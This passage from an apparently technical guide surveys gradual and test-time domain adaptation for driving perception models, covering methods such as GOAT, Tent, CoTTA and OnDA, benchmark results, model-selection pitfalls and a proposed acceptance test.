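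The new bound explains why adding steps eventually stops helping. If the path length stays fixed, each extra step adds sampling error. In experiments on rotated digits, colour-shifted digits, portraits and a table of forest data, Wang and colleagues found that target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. If a team has a fixed number of dusk images, adding steps also leaves fewer images for each one.

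### When intermediate images are missing

A car parked through dusk has no intermediate images to learn from. One remedy is to construct intermediate data from the day and night images. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with optimal transport, which pairs points from the two domains so that moving one set onto the other takes the least total movement. Moving each point to its partner in a straight line at constant speed then gives the shortest path between the domains.

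The GOAT method works on features from the first layers of the network. For a source feature z₀ paired with a target feature z₁, the generated feature a fraction s of the way between them is (1 − s)z₀ + s z₁. The remaining layers then self-train on each generated domain in order. When some real intermediate domains exist, GOAT fills the gaps between them. Exact pairing is slow for large datasets because its running time grows faster than the cube of their size, but an approximate version reduces this to roughly the square.

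The table compares gradual self-training on the real domains alone with GOAT, which adds generated domains. The digits in the first pair of columns rotate by 45 degrees, less than in Kumar and colleagues' test. The colour-shifted digits have a constant added to every pixel. Most of the GOAT scores use the best of four settings for the number of generated domains.

| Real intermediate domains | Rotated digits, real only | Rotated digits, GOAT | Colour shift, real only | Colour shift, GOAT | Portraits, real only | Portraits, GOAT |
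|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 40.5 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 90.3 | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| 4 | 75.5 | 86.4 | 77.4 | 91.3 | 82.0 | 83.6 |

Without any real intermediate domains, GOAT nearly doubled accuracy on the colour shift but did not improve it on rotation. This is probably because the colour shift adds a constant, which moves every image in a straight line, so a straight path passes through the true intermediate images. Rotation follows a curve, so a straight path between its ends misses them. Real domains along the curve divide it into shorter pieces, which straight lines fit better.

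Fog lies between these cases. Suppose software averages a clear image with a foggy one in which b = 0.02. Objects 5 m away keep 95% of their contrast in the average, and objects 100 m away keep 57%. In real fog of half the density, the figures would be 95% and 37%. The average is right near the camera but far too clear in the distance. GOAT interpolates features, not pixels, so this calculation does not apply to it directly. Still, a team that has a fog renderer would do better to render the intermediate densities than to average images, and the rendered images would come with labels.

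Flow matching learns the movement between domains instead of calculating it pair by pair. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict a feature's velocity, meaning how fast and in what direction it should move. During training, they take a feature from the current domain and one from the next, pick a random point on the line between them, and penalise the network if the velocity it predicts there differs from the displacement between the two features. This is ordinary regression and needs no discriminator.

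The two features may come from different classes, so the learned motion could move car features towards tree features. To prevent this, a second velocity network moves labelled source features towards the current domain, and a fixed source classifier must still classify them correctly. Removing this check lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average over four datasets.

The full method scored 97.0% on rotated digits, 99.2% on colour-shifted digits and 87.6% on portraits, but the comparison with older methods is unreliable. On rotated digits, Huang and colleagues list 83.8% for gradual self-training and 86.4% for GOAT. Kumar and colleagues had published the same 83.8% for rotations of up to 60 degrees, and He and colleagues had published the same 86.4% for rotations of up to 45 degrees. The main results also have no error margins.

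Flow matching doesn't solve the parked car problem either. It needs real intermediate domains in a known order, and Huang and colleagues list missing domains and abrupt changes among its limitations. In a test with one intermediate domain between 0 and 60 degrees, accuracy was highest when that domain was near the midpoint.

*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) proposes training a model on two neighbouring domains together while gradually shifting the weight in the loss from the earlier domain to the later one. Ordinary gradual self-training finishes with one domain before switching to the next. Dynamic weighting makes training smoother, but it doesn't add appearances that are missing from both sets of images.

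### Small steps on real roads

Adapting in small steps helped most on the tests least like driving. Kumar, Wang, He and Huang and their colleagues used digits, portraits, artificial clouds and forest data, with no weather or night driving. The traffic camera of 2014 recorded real fog, snow and darkness, and the Oxford drives contain real changes of light. Small steps beat a single step by 1.5 points on the Oxford drives, compared with 55 on rotated digits.

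Street scenes also violate several of the assumptions. The share of each class changes as people go home, and headlights and street lamps appear suddenly. As a scene gets darker, even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes, so α* rises along the path. Adapting in small steps can help a model match that classifier but not outperform it.

All these experiments also used small networks. A large pretrained encoder is already robust to much of the change in appearance, so it could label dusk images better from the start and might need the intermediate steps less.

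Dusk is still a good place to try the approach, because a team can collect the missing images cheaply. It can drive one route repeatedly from before sunset until dark and sort the frames by measured light rather than by time, since cloudy evenings darken earlier. It would also help to collect extra images just before and just after the street lights come on. With a small labelled set at each light level, the team could check whether a step had gone wrong before building the next one on it.

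The team can run all the steps offline and release only the finished models, which it can test like any other frozen model. Keeping one for each light level also avoids adapting back to daylight every morning.

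## Updating the model while it runs

A team can complete every adaptation described so far before deploying the model. Test-time adaptation keeps updating the model while it is on the road, so a mistake on one frame can change the model's predictions on every later frame.

Online methods range from recomputing a few averages to retraining every weight. Changing more of the model lets it adapt further, but also does more damage when the training signal is wrong.

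### Recomputing normalisation averages

The least intrusive method leaves the learned weights alone. It replaces the averages stored in each batch normalisation layer with running averages of recent frames. If a new batch has mean m and variance v in some channel, the update is

μ ← (1 − λ)μ + λm and σ² ← (1 − λ)σ² + λv,

where λ sets how fast old frames fade. The edge channel from the earlier example had a mean of 5 at noon and 2 at night. With λ = 0.1, μ drops to 4.7 after one night batch and to about 3.0 after ten. A larger λ follows the light faster, but it also follows whatever happens to be in front of the camera.

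Another version weights the two sets of averages by image count, μ = (Nμ_source + nm)/(N + n), where n is the number of new images and N is the number of images the source averages should count as. The best N depends on how much conditions have changed, which the team doesn't know.

According to Maharana and colleagues, methods of this kind generally need batches of 64 or more to make reliable estimates. On video at 30 frames per second, 64 consecutive frames cover about two seconds of nearly the same scene, so the averages can reflect the passing traffic more than the light. NOTE (2022) avoids some of this problem by computing statistics for each image separately, so it can work with a batch of one.

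Many transformer networks use layer normalisation instead, which computes its averages within a single image. They have no stored averages to replace, so this method has no effect on them.

### Entropy minimisation in Tent

Tent (2021) uses the current batch's averages and also trains the scale γ and offset β that follow them, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. After each batch, it lowers the entropy H of the predictions by one gradient step with learning rate α:

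γ ← γ − α ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − α ∂H/∂β.

A good model is usually confident on familiar images, so making it more confident on unfamiliar ones is meant to bring their features closer to those of familiar images. However, entropy measures the model's uncertainty without using the correct answer, so lowering it can also make the model more confident in wrong predictions.

Suppose the model gives a dim shape a probability of 0.6 for "person" and 0.4 for "pole". With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.67. Moving the prediction to (0.9, 0.1) cuts it to 0.33, whatever the shape is. The ordinary training loss against the true label would fall from 0.51 to 0.11 if the shape is a person, but rise from 0.92 to 2.30 if it is a pole. Because Tent minimizes entropy, the change would improve its objective even if the shape is a pole.

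The gradient makes this worse because a fairly confident mistake moves the parameters more than a hesitant one. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the class scores, and the slope of the entropy with respect to z is −zp(1 − p). A step that lowers the entropy moves z away from zero, towards whichever class already leads. The size of the slope is 0.10 at p = 0.6, peaks at about 0.22 near p = 0.82, and falls to 0.05 at p = 0.99.

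Each γ and β applies to a whole channel, so an update prompted by one pole affects every other object too. The resulting errors then affect the next update. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, Tent had an error rate of 20.7% in one pass through the corruptions, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model. Maharana and colleagues report that Tent's error rate can exceed 50% after ten passes, which is worse than leaving the model unadapted.

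### Collapse to a few classes

A model can reach zero entropy, the lowest possible, by labelling every pixel "road" with complete certainty. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*. They used a model built on CLIP, which classifies each patch of an image by comparing its features with text descriptions of the classes. When they minimised entropy on corrupted everyday photographs, the number of classes that received more than 1% of the predictions fell from nearly 20 to between 1 and 3 within 500 updates.

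This network used layer normalisation, which doesn't average over a batch, and the researchers trained only its scales and offsets. It still collapsed, so avoiding batch averages and training few parameters don't prevent collapse. Entropy fell steadily, and an engineer who monitored it alone would have thought the model was improving. A drop in the number of predicted classes is a better warning sign, although a real motorway scene at night may also contain very few classes.

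One remedy is to reward variety across the batch while still rewarding confidence on each patch. Two patches with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) each have an entropy of 0.33 nats, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69. If both patches were (0.9, 0.1), the average would have an entropy of only 0.33. Doloriel and colleagues add a term that raises the entropy of the average. A second term compares the features with those of a frozen source model and penalises movement away from the class text that model assigned or towards other classes.

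Their method stayed stable where plain entropy minimisation collapsed. It gained more than 8 points of mIoU over the unadapted model on the corrupted photographs and about 3 on Foggy Cityscapes. But both terms can limit useful changes. The variety term assumes that the usual classes are still present, and the frozen model is an unreliable reference when its assignments are wrong.

### CoTTA's teacher and random restoration

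Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed CoTTA for streams whose conditions keep changing. It can train every weight in the network, and uses a slow-moving teacher like the one in offline self-training. Both copies start as the source model, and each new image x then goes through four steps:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities q. If the frozen source model's confidence on x is below a threshold, CoTTA replaces q with the teacher's average prediction over N randomly altered copies of x.
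2. The student's weights S take a gradient step to lower −Σ q(c) ln p(c), where p is the student's prediction.
3. The teacher's weights T become aT + (1 − a)S, with a typically 0.999.
4. For each student weight, a random draw gives m = 1 with a small probability r and m = 0 otherwise. The weight becomes mS₀ + (1 − m)S, where S₀ is its source value.

The system outputs the teacher's prediction. Averaging over time and over altered copies makes the targets less erratic, and the confidence check can't drift because the source model never changes.

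The slope of the loss with respect to the student's class scores is p − q. While the two copies of the model are still identical, this slope is zero for any image processed without altered versions, so that image doesn't update the student. Early learning therefore has to come from images on which the source model is unsure, which may be one reason CoTTA starts slowly.

Step 4 guards against forgetting clear weather. If r is 0.01, each weight has a 63% chance of being reset to its source value at least once in 100 updates. These resets limit how long an error can persist in a student weight, but they also pull a model that has adapted well to night back towards its daytime source weights. Instead of choosing weights at random, PETAL (2023) restores those estimated to matter little for the predictions.

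*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) found that CoTTA improved only moderately at first but overtook other methods later in the stream. In a longer test, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated CIFAR-10-C 100 times and found that CoTTA with an averaging factor of 0.9999 eventually fell below a rival technique that the paper calls IT. This suggests that slower averaging postpones the drift but does not stop it.

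### Filtering what the model learns from

EATA (2022) keeps Tent's objective but, as *Discover Your Neighbors* (2024) describes it, discards high-entropy images and penalises large changes to important parameters. In outline, each update takes a gradient step on

(average H over images with H < H₀) + k Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,source)².

H₀ is the entropy cutoff and k sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information of parameter i, estimated from the squared gradients on source images, so the team has to compute it before deployment. With two classes and a cutoff of 0.5 nats, the filter would drop the prediction (0.6, 0.4) and keep (0.9, 0.1), whether or not either is correct. The confident mistakes that change the model most would therefore still get through.

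SAR (2023) also filters images. It targets three conditions that upset Tent, namely batches that mix several kinds of weather, very small batches and a lopsided mix of classes. It looks for parameters where the entropy stays low even after a small disturbance:

minimise over w the maximum of H(x; w + d), with ‖d‖ ≤ r.

In practice, this type of method first moves the parameters a distance r in the direction that increases the loss, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. The update aims to move the model toward a flat region of the loss, where one noisy image does less harm.

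RoTTA (2023) handles correlated video. It trains the student on a class-balanced memory bank of recent images instead of the latest batch, so 200 consecutive lorry images can fill only the lorry share of the bank. RoTTA updates the normalisation averages with the running-average rule given above, and updates its teacher as CoTTA does. Sorting by class suits photographs of single objects better than street scenes, where nearly every frame contains road, buildings and sky.

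The table gives error rates (lower is better) after one pass through 15 corruptions. ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions to 1,000 classes of photographs. Maharana and colleagues collected the results for convolutional networks. The transformer results come from *Dance Across Shifts* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which started from models pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, convolutional | ImageNet-C, convolutional | CIFAR-10-C, transformer | ImageNet-C, transformer |
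|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 82.0 | 19.2 | 60.3 |
| New normalisation averages | 20.4 | 65.2 | – | – |
| Tent | 20.7 | 62.5 | 16.1 | 56.0 |
| EATA | 17.8 | 58.8 | 13.0 | 49.8 |
| SAR | 20.3 | 57.2 | – | – |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 56.2 | 20.4 | 55.5 |
| RoTTA | 14.7 | – | – | – |

On the convolutional networks, new averages alone account for most of the improvement, and Tent's gradient steps add no further improvement on CIFAR-10-C. The ranking of the methods also changes with the network. CoTTA beats EATA on both convolutional networks, but on the transformers EATA is well ahead, and CoTTA does worse than no adaptation on CIFAR-10-C.

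Zhu and colleagues did better still, with error rates of 9.1% and 44.1% on the two transformer tests. Their method stores a small set of labelled computer-generated images. At each update, it gives these images the colours and feature statistics of the current batch and trains the model on them using their true labels, which removes much of the dependence on pseudo-labels. The method would be harder to apply to street scenes, where every pixel of a generated image needs a correct label.

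### Resets and long streams

RDumb (2023) addresses forgetting and collapse by resetting the model to its source weights at fixed intervals. On long streams, this simple method rivaled far more elaborate ones. RDumb also introduced a benchmark in which, according to Maharana and colleagues, corruptions blend into one another over a very long timescale instead of switching abruptly.

A reset puts a hard limit on how long any mistake can last. CoTTA's random restoration similarly resets individual weights, so some of its benefit may come from forgetting mistakes rather than from its better targets. Any new online method should therefore have to beat a reset schedule, which takes almost no work to implement.

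Resets also erase useful learning. If a model needs 200 updates to adapt to darkness and resets every 1,000, it is only partly adapted for a fifth of the night. After a reset at midnight, a model suited to noon also has to label midnight frames without first adapting to the dusk images that made gradual adaptation work. ReservoirTTA (2025) uses test streams in which old conditions return, so a method that recognises them can reuse what it learned before.

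### Adapting through a rainstorm

In *Online Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation in Ever-Changing Conditions*, Panagiotakopoulos, Dovesi and colleagues (2022) added computer-generated rain to Cityscapes at five intensities, from 25 to 200 mm. The rain increased step by step to the heaviest level, then decreased until the weather was clear again. Each level lasted about 9,000 frames, or five minutes of video. The network was DeepLabv2 with a smaller encoder than usual.

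Their method, OnDA, uses two teachers. One is the frozen source model, and the other is a copy of the adapted model saved at the end of the previous rain level. The pseudo-label for a pixel is the class with the highest value of

(δ × frozen prediction + (1 − δ) × saved prediction) × w,

where w is larger for classes whose average feature lies close to the pixel's own. The frozen model's confidence falls as the rain gets heavier, so OnDA uses it to set δ. High confidence gives δ = 1 and low confidence gives δ = 0. In between, OnDA chooses the frozen teacher if confidence is rising and the saved one if it is falling. It also keeps training on 1,000 labelled clear images, called a replay buffer, so it doesn't meet the usual condition of working without source data.

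The table gives mIoU as the storm grows, and again once the weather has cleared.

| Method | 25 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm | 200 mm | Clear again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.1 | 48.7 | 34.4 | 18.5 | 64.5 |
| New normalisation averages | 58.2 | 51.1 | 39.7 | 27.9 | 64.4 |
| Tent | 57.1 | 48.1 | 33.6 | 15.8 | 60.5 |
| Tent with replay buffer | 57.6 | 50.0 | 37.4 | 20.5 | 64.3 |
| OnDA, saved teacher only | 60.4 | 57.8 | 52.7 | 41.2 | 53.3 |
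| OnDA, switching teachers | 60.4 | 57.3 | 52.0 | 42.2 | 64.8 |

Tent lost 2.7 points in the heaviest rain and 4 points on clear images afterwards. OnDA with only the saved teacher is the clearest case of forgetting, because it more than doubled the source model's score at 200 mm of rain and then lost 11 points in clear weather. Switching teachers avoided that loss. Adding a replay buffer of just 100 images also raised the score on returning to clear weather from 57.5 to 63.0.

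A model adapted offline to all the rain levels at once scored 23.7 at 200 mm, so adapting to the levels in order seems to have helped a great deal. In fog with 75 m visibility, OnDA reached 42.1, compared with 31.9 for offline adaptation and 25.2 for the source model. These gaps are much larger than the 1.5-point benefit of small steps on the Oxford drives. The rain experiment is also much easier, because every level shows the same streets with more rain drawn on them.

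The most useful test for deciding whether to reset the model began with 200 mm rain, without any gradual build-up. OnDA failed to adapt when it started from the source model, but after one earlier storm it quickly reached the score it had achieved through gradual adaptation. Resetting the model between the storms would have removed that ability.

### Ten rounds of real bad weather

The standard online test on real driving images starts with SegFormer trained on Cityscapes and runs it through ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow, repeating the sequence ten times. These are the mIoU scores that Maharana and colleagues give:

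| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| New normalisation averages | 68.5 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Tent | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 71.5 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| Hybrid-TTA | 74.2 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

*Hybrid-TTA* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 62.2 for its own method, which agrees with the survey's figure. It also lists 63.4 for a slower version that averages over altered copies of each image. The survey compiled the Tent and CoTTA scores itself, so small differences between those rows are less reliable.

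The survey says that Tent and the new averages failed because SegFormer uses layer normalisation, but that can't be the whole explanation. If these methods had updated nothing, the score would have stayed at 56.7, so they must have changed some layers, perhaps in the decoder, and made them worse. Tent also failed in the rain experiment, on a network where new averages worked well.

For each frame, Hybrid-TTA trains either every weight in the network or only small added modules called adapters. It trains every weight when the student's segmentation loss L exceeds kτ, which is used as a sign that conditions have changed. Here τ is a running average of L that starts at zero and is updated by τ ← 0.999τ + 0.001L. As in MIC, the student learns to match the teacher's labels on a partly masked image. It also reconstructs the hidden pixels, which gives it a training signal that doesn't depend on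 pseudo-labels.

This rule reacts within one frame to a sudden change, but takes a long time to settle. With k = 1.5 and a constant loss, it would report a change on each of roughly the first 1,100 frames. An unusually hard junction could also trigger it when the weather hasn't changed.

A gain of 5.5 points over the source model is useful, but the ten rounds repeat the same sequence, unlike real driving. A better encoder appears to help more, since the frozen DINOv2 described earlier scored 71.5 on ACDC's validation images without adaptation. The tests differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a team with an older network would probably do better to replace it before considering online updates.

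### Compute and memory

An ordinary prediction needs one forward pass. Tent adds a backward pass, which requires keeping intermediate results in memory. CoTTA also needs a second network and, for unfamiliar images, many altered copies of each image. Zhu and colleagues measured this overhead on a transformer that classified small corrupted photographs into 100 classes.

| Method | Error rate (%) | Time relative to no adaptation | Memory (GiB) |
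|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.0 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Tent | 43.5 | 2 | 5.3 |
| CoTTA | 42.7 | 22 | 9.8 |
| Generated images, restyled | 29.8 | 9 | 19.9 |

If the same ratios held in a car whose model can process at most 30 frames per second, Tent would cut the rate to 15 and CoTTA to about 1.4. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 10 m between CoTTA's predictions. That slowdown would come with an improvement of 1.3 percentage points.

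Some designs need less computation. Hybrid-TTA runs at about 20 times the frame rate of the fastest comparable recent methods, according to Park and colleagues, partly because it doesn't need altered copies. EcoTTA (2023) freezes the source network and trains small attached modules, while FOA (2024) uses only forward passes. A vehicle can also update less often, such as only after a detected change, or train a second copy of the model in the background while the first keeps predicting. Even so, Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues say the computation OnDA requires is a serious obstacle to running it in real time.

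### Hostile inputs

Wulfmeier and colleagues raised the risk that misleading images could have lasting effects, and this risk applies to any model that learns from its input. Someone who controls part of the camera's view has some influence over the model's parameters, even without access to the vehicle's software.

How long that influence lasts depends on what the method updates. Suppose a channel's running mean is 5, and one manipulated frame has a mean of 25. With λ = 0.1, the stored mean jumps to 7. After ten normal frames it has fallen to about 5.7, and the remaining excess soon disappears. A change to a trained weight doesn't decay this way, and it can grow if the altered model then produces wrong pseudo-labels that reinforce it.

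Several of the methods above contain partial safeguards. Resets and random restoration limit how long a change can last, and penalties on movement away from the source weights limit its size. A class-balanced memory bank stops one kind of image from dominating training, and SoTTA (2023) combines such a bank with a confidence filter to keep out noisy images. SoTTA also reports a test on a stream containing adversarial images, which are designed to mislead a model. Tests on artificial corruptions, unbalanced streams and bad weather are weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker can choose images on which the model is confidently wrong, and those easily pass an entropy filter.

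Training only a small set of parameters, with a fixed limit on how far they can change, would reduce what an attacker could achieve. The vehicle can also run the source model alongside the adapted one, since no image can alter the source model's weights. If the two increasingly disagree, the cause could be an attack, a collapse or successful adaptation to the dark, so someone still has to find out which.

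## Testing an adapted model before relying on it

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the weight of an adversarial loss or the step at which training stops. Unsupervised domain adaptation is meant for targets without labels, so a team using it has to choose these settings without labels too. Researchers, however, usually try many settings on a benchmark and report the one that scores best on the labelled target images. *Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) called this a contradiction and noted that it biases the reported accuracy.

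Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, checked 49 conference papers and the official code that came with 35 of them. In 30 of the 35, the code picked the model using all the target labels, and in three more it made some use of them. Six papers claimed to use a label-free method, but the code for five of them used target labels. The practice has continued. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chose its own model without labels in one experiment, but notes that all the methods in the comparison report their best accuracy according to the labels.

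### How much of the gain survives

Musgrave and colleagues then reran methods from 20 papers on image classification. At first they kept the target labels for selection, but gave every method the same search over 100 random settings and scored it on images that it had not adapted to. Papers from 2021 had reported an average lead of 32.5 points over the unadapted model on the most favourable task in OfficeHome, a set of drawings and photographs of household objects. In the rerun, the largest lead was 12.7 points. (Smaller training sets explain part of the difference.)

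Next they used a label-free score to choose the method, the settings and the stopping point, after discarding any model with less than 98% of the source model's accuracy on source images. The table averages their results over 11 tasks.

| How the model was chosen | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target labels | about 82 |
| Information maximisation | 68.7 |
| Deep embedded validation (DEV) | 67.5 |
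| Soft neighbourhood density (SND) | 3.2 |
| No adaptation | 71.5 |

On average, a team would have done better to leave the model unchanged than to use any of these scores. The last row comes from a different split of the images, but results on the two splits differed by less than two points elsewhere in the study.

The scores work better when the team chooses the method in advance. MCC, one of the most accurate methods, then lost only 3.3 points when selection used DEV instead of labels. Other pairings of score and method lost far more, up to 57.8 points, and most varied too much between tasks for a team to predict the loss on a new one.

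### Label-free scores and their failures

| Score | What it rewards | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Correct answers on labelled source images | A model can keep its clear-day accuracy and still fail at night |
| Entropy | Confident predictions on target images | Prefers a model that gives one class to everything |
| Information maximisation | Confidence on each image, variety over the whole set | Cannot tell whether the classes are the right ones |
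| Reverse validation | Source accuracy of a second model, adapted back from the first one's pseudo-labels | Doubles the training time |
| DEV | Low loss on the source images that look most like target images | A handful of images can decide the result |
| SND | Target features with many close neighbours | Scores highly if all features fall into one cluster |
| Consistency | The same answer for altered copies of an image | A constant answer is perfectly consistent |

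Information maximisation rules out the simplest collapse because it rewards varied predictions as well as confident ones. However, the score would not change if a model called every person a pole and every pole a person, so it can't detect the class swaps that feature alignment allows.

DEV has a better theoretical basis, set out in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a 2019 conference paper. A domain classifier estimates how likely each source image is to belong to the target, and DEV weights that image's loss accordingly. When the domains barely overlap, a few images can dominate the estimate. If 995 of 1,000 noon images get a weight of 0.01 and five hazy ones get 198, the estimate of performance in fog depends almost entirely on those five. DEV also applies a correction that divides by the variance of the weights, so its scores can become arbitrarily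 large.

The evidence on SND is conflicting. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021), which introduced SND, tested it on classification and segmentation and reports that it avoided catastrophic choices where other scores picked bad checkpoints. In experiments by Musgrave and colleagues, higher SND tended to go with lower accuracy, and the models it chose did no better than random guessing. Their wide search probably produced more collapsed models that SND could wrongly favor.

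More recent results are mixed too. *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that its scores agreed with target accuracy in most cases and found better settings than manual tuning for four methods. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) found that scores varied in how well they predicted accuracy, and suggests computing them on unlabelled target images that weren't used for adaptation. A team with plenty of foggy footage can easily set some aside for this, but it still won't know whether the scores predict accuracy in its own case.

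### Pitfalls in test-time adaptation

Online methods are at least as sensitive to their settings. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, found that some failed catastrophically when their settings had been chosen for a different scenario. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the test labels to choose settings, which shows roughly the best each method can do. Even then, no method handled every common type of shift, and the benefit depended heavily on the starting model.

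*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) repeated this kind of comparison with settings chosen without labels. It tested seven methods on five classification datasets, in batches of ten images. One selection rule, proposed in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), was to reuse the settings that worked best on another dataset. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted model scored 18.0%. MEMO adapts to one image at a time and returns to the source weights after each.

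| Rule for choosing settings | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 28.0 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Best settings from another dataset | 31.1 | 14.6 | 23.9 |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 22.6 |
| Most consistent predictions | 29.8 | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| SND | 28.0 | 19.3 | 23.4 |
| 100 random target labels | 30.3 | 32.3 | 23.6 |
| All target labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 25.0 |

EATA beats Tent by almost five points when all the labels are used to choose settings, but loses to it under three of the five label-free rules. With borrowed settings, EATA does worse than no adaptation. Part of its lead with labels may come from the search itself, because the researchers tried 16 configurations of EATA and only eight of Tent, which gave EATA more chances to score well by luck. MEMO's results hardly depend on the rule, but it runs about ten times slower than the others.

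Choosing settings was harder on longer streams. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent scored 28.7% with borrowed settings and 60.4% with the best settings, while the unadapted model scored 53.6%. On DomainNet-126, a set of drawings, paintings and photographs, six of the seven methods scored below the unadapted model even when all the labels were available.

Selecting settings with a hundred labelled target images usually brought accuracy within a point of selecting them with every label. Musgrave and colleagues and the paper that introduced DEV argue that anyone who has such labels should train on them instead. This objection is fair for a benchmark of unsupervised methods, and training on a hundred labels did add nine points to DeepLabv2 on ACDC. But a team about to release a model needs labelled target images for the final test anyway, and should split them by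 drive into separate sets for training, selecting settings and acceptance testing. The selection set can be small, since it mostly has to separate working models from broken ones, but the acceptance set needs to be larger, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 100 independent images has a margin of error of nine points either way.

### Gradual change in SHIFT

Sun and colleagues used a driving simulator to create SHIFT, a dataset for testing gradual change with labels on every frame. It has 4,850 sequences from eight locations, with 2.5 million labelled frames and more than 70 hours of driving. Conditions stay fixed in 4,250 sequences. In the other 600, they change gradually and then change back, which takes between 20 seconds and about 33 minutes.

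Sun and colleagues first adapted a segmentation model offline with ADVENT, the adversarial method that did badly on ACDC. The table gives mIoU in the target condition. The same model scored 83.6 on clear days.

| Target | No adaptation | One step | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 59.1 | 57.3 |

At night and in rain, adapting the model in small steps worked better than adapting it in a single step, but in fog, adaptation was harmful and small steps made it worse. A team can't assume that a schedule that worked for dusk will also work for fog.

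They then ran Tent on every frame of the changing sequences. Slower changes needed a lower learning rate. In the fastest sequences, the rate that gave the best results in the target condition also caused the largest drop in performance in clear daytime, and the model did not recover when the scene returned to day. Someone who ended the test before day returned would therefore choose the rate that most harms daytime performance.

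Sun and colleagues argue that conclusions from SHIFT carry over to real roads, because methods ranked the same way on SHIFT and on BDD100K. Their calibration results only partly support this. On clear days, the ordinary network's expected calibration error was 3.3% in the simulator and 9.6% on real images. At night it was much higher on both, at 64.7% and 48.6%. In rain, it was 64.3% in the simulator but 7.7% on real images, and in fog 48.8% but 9.7%. A team relying on the simulator would have expected the network to be badly calibrated in rain, but on real images it was slightly better calibrated in rain than on clear days.

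A simulator also contains only the effects its developers modelled. It can't show how a particular camera's exposure control reacts to street lights, or how a worn wiper affects the image, unless someone has measured these effects and programmed them in.

Simulated streams are still good for choosing settings. In *On the Road to Online Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Volpi, De Jorge and colleagues trained models on computer-game images and tuned the adaptation on simulated sequences. They then tested it once on real sequences, with no further changes, so the real labels played no part in choosing the settings.

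### Why separate blocks miss gradual drift

A stream made from ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images has one condition per block, so conditions change only at the boundaries between blocks. It contains no thickening mist or dusk, because the dataset includes only stretches where the condition was intense. The stream measures how a method recovers from an abrupt change and how it performs in steady bad weather, but a method could fail completely during the transition from day to night without any effect on its score.

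A test made only of abrupt changes can mislead, as Hybrid-TTA's rule for detecting change shows. The rule triggers when the loss exceeds 1.5 times its running average. If the loss doubles at a block boundary, the rule triggers at once. If the loss doubles steadily over a half-hour dusk at 30 frames per second, the rule never triggers. The average lags by roughly 1,000 frames, and in that time the loss rises by less than 2% of its starting value, so it never gets more than 2% above its average. A test made only of smooth changes would miss the abrupt changes at tunnels and car parks.

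### An acceptance test

The following procedure covers both frozen and online models. Frozen models don't need the reset comparison in step 2, any of step 3, or the different orders in step 6.

1. Fix the settings, the pass limits and the acceptance drives before looking at any acceptance score. Run the final version once.
2. Compare it with the unadapted source model. Compare an online method with periodic resets as well, as in RDumb.
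3. Run online methods on streams lasting hours, with gradual changes, sudden changes and conditions that return, such as day, night and day again.
4. Save a copy of the model after each change and score it on labelled clear-day images.
5. Report the score for each important class in each condition, and name the lowest one next to the mean.
6. Repeat the test with at least five random seeds and several orders of drives. *Back to the Source* (2022) found that Tent is sensitive to the order of the data and fails on single images or unshuffled classes, so the frames must arrive as they would in the vehicle.
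7. Measure calibration separately in each condition.
8. Feed in frames at the camera's real speed. A method that needs 100 milliseconds per frame can process only one frame in three at 30 frames per second, so score the other two using its latest finished prediction.

Testing methods on a stream that arrives at constant speed can change which one performs best. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* tested methods this way, and SHOT, from 2020, outperformed the slower SAR, from 2023.

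### When the mean rises and people at night get worse

Suppose a team tests a frozen adapted model on 12 labelled drives in each condition and gets these invented scores:

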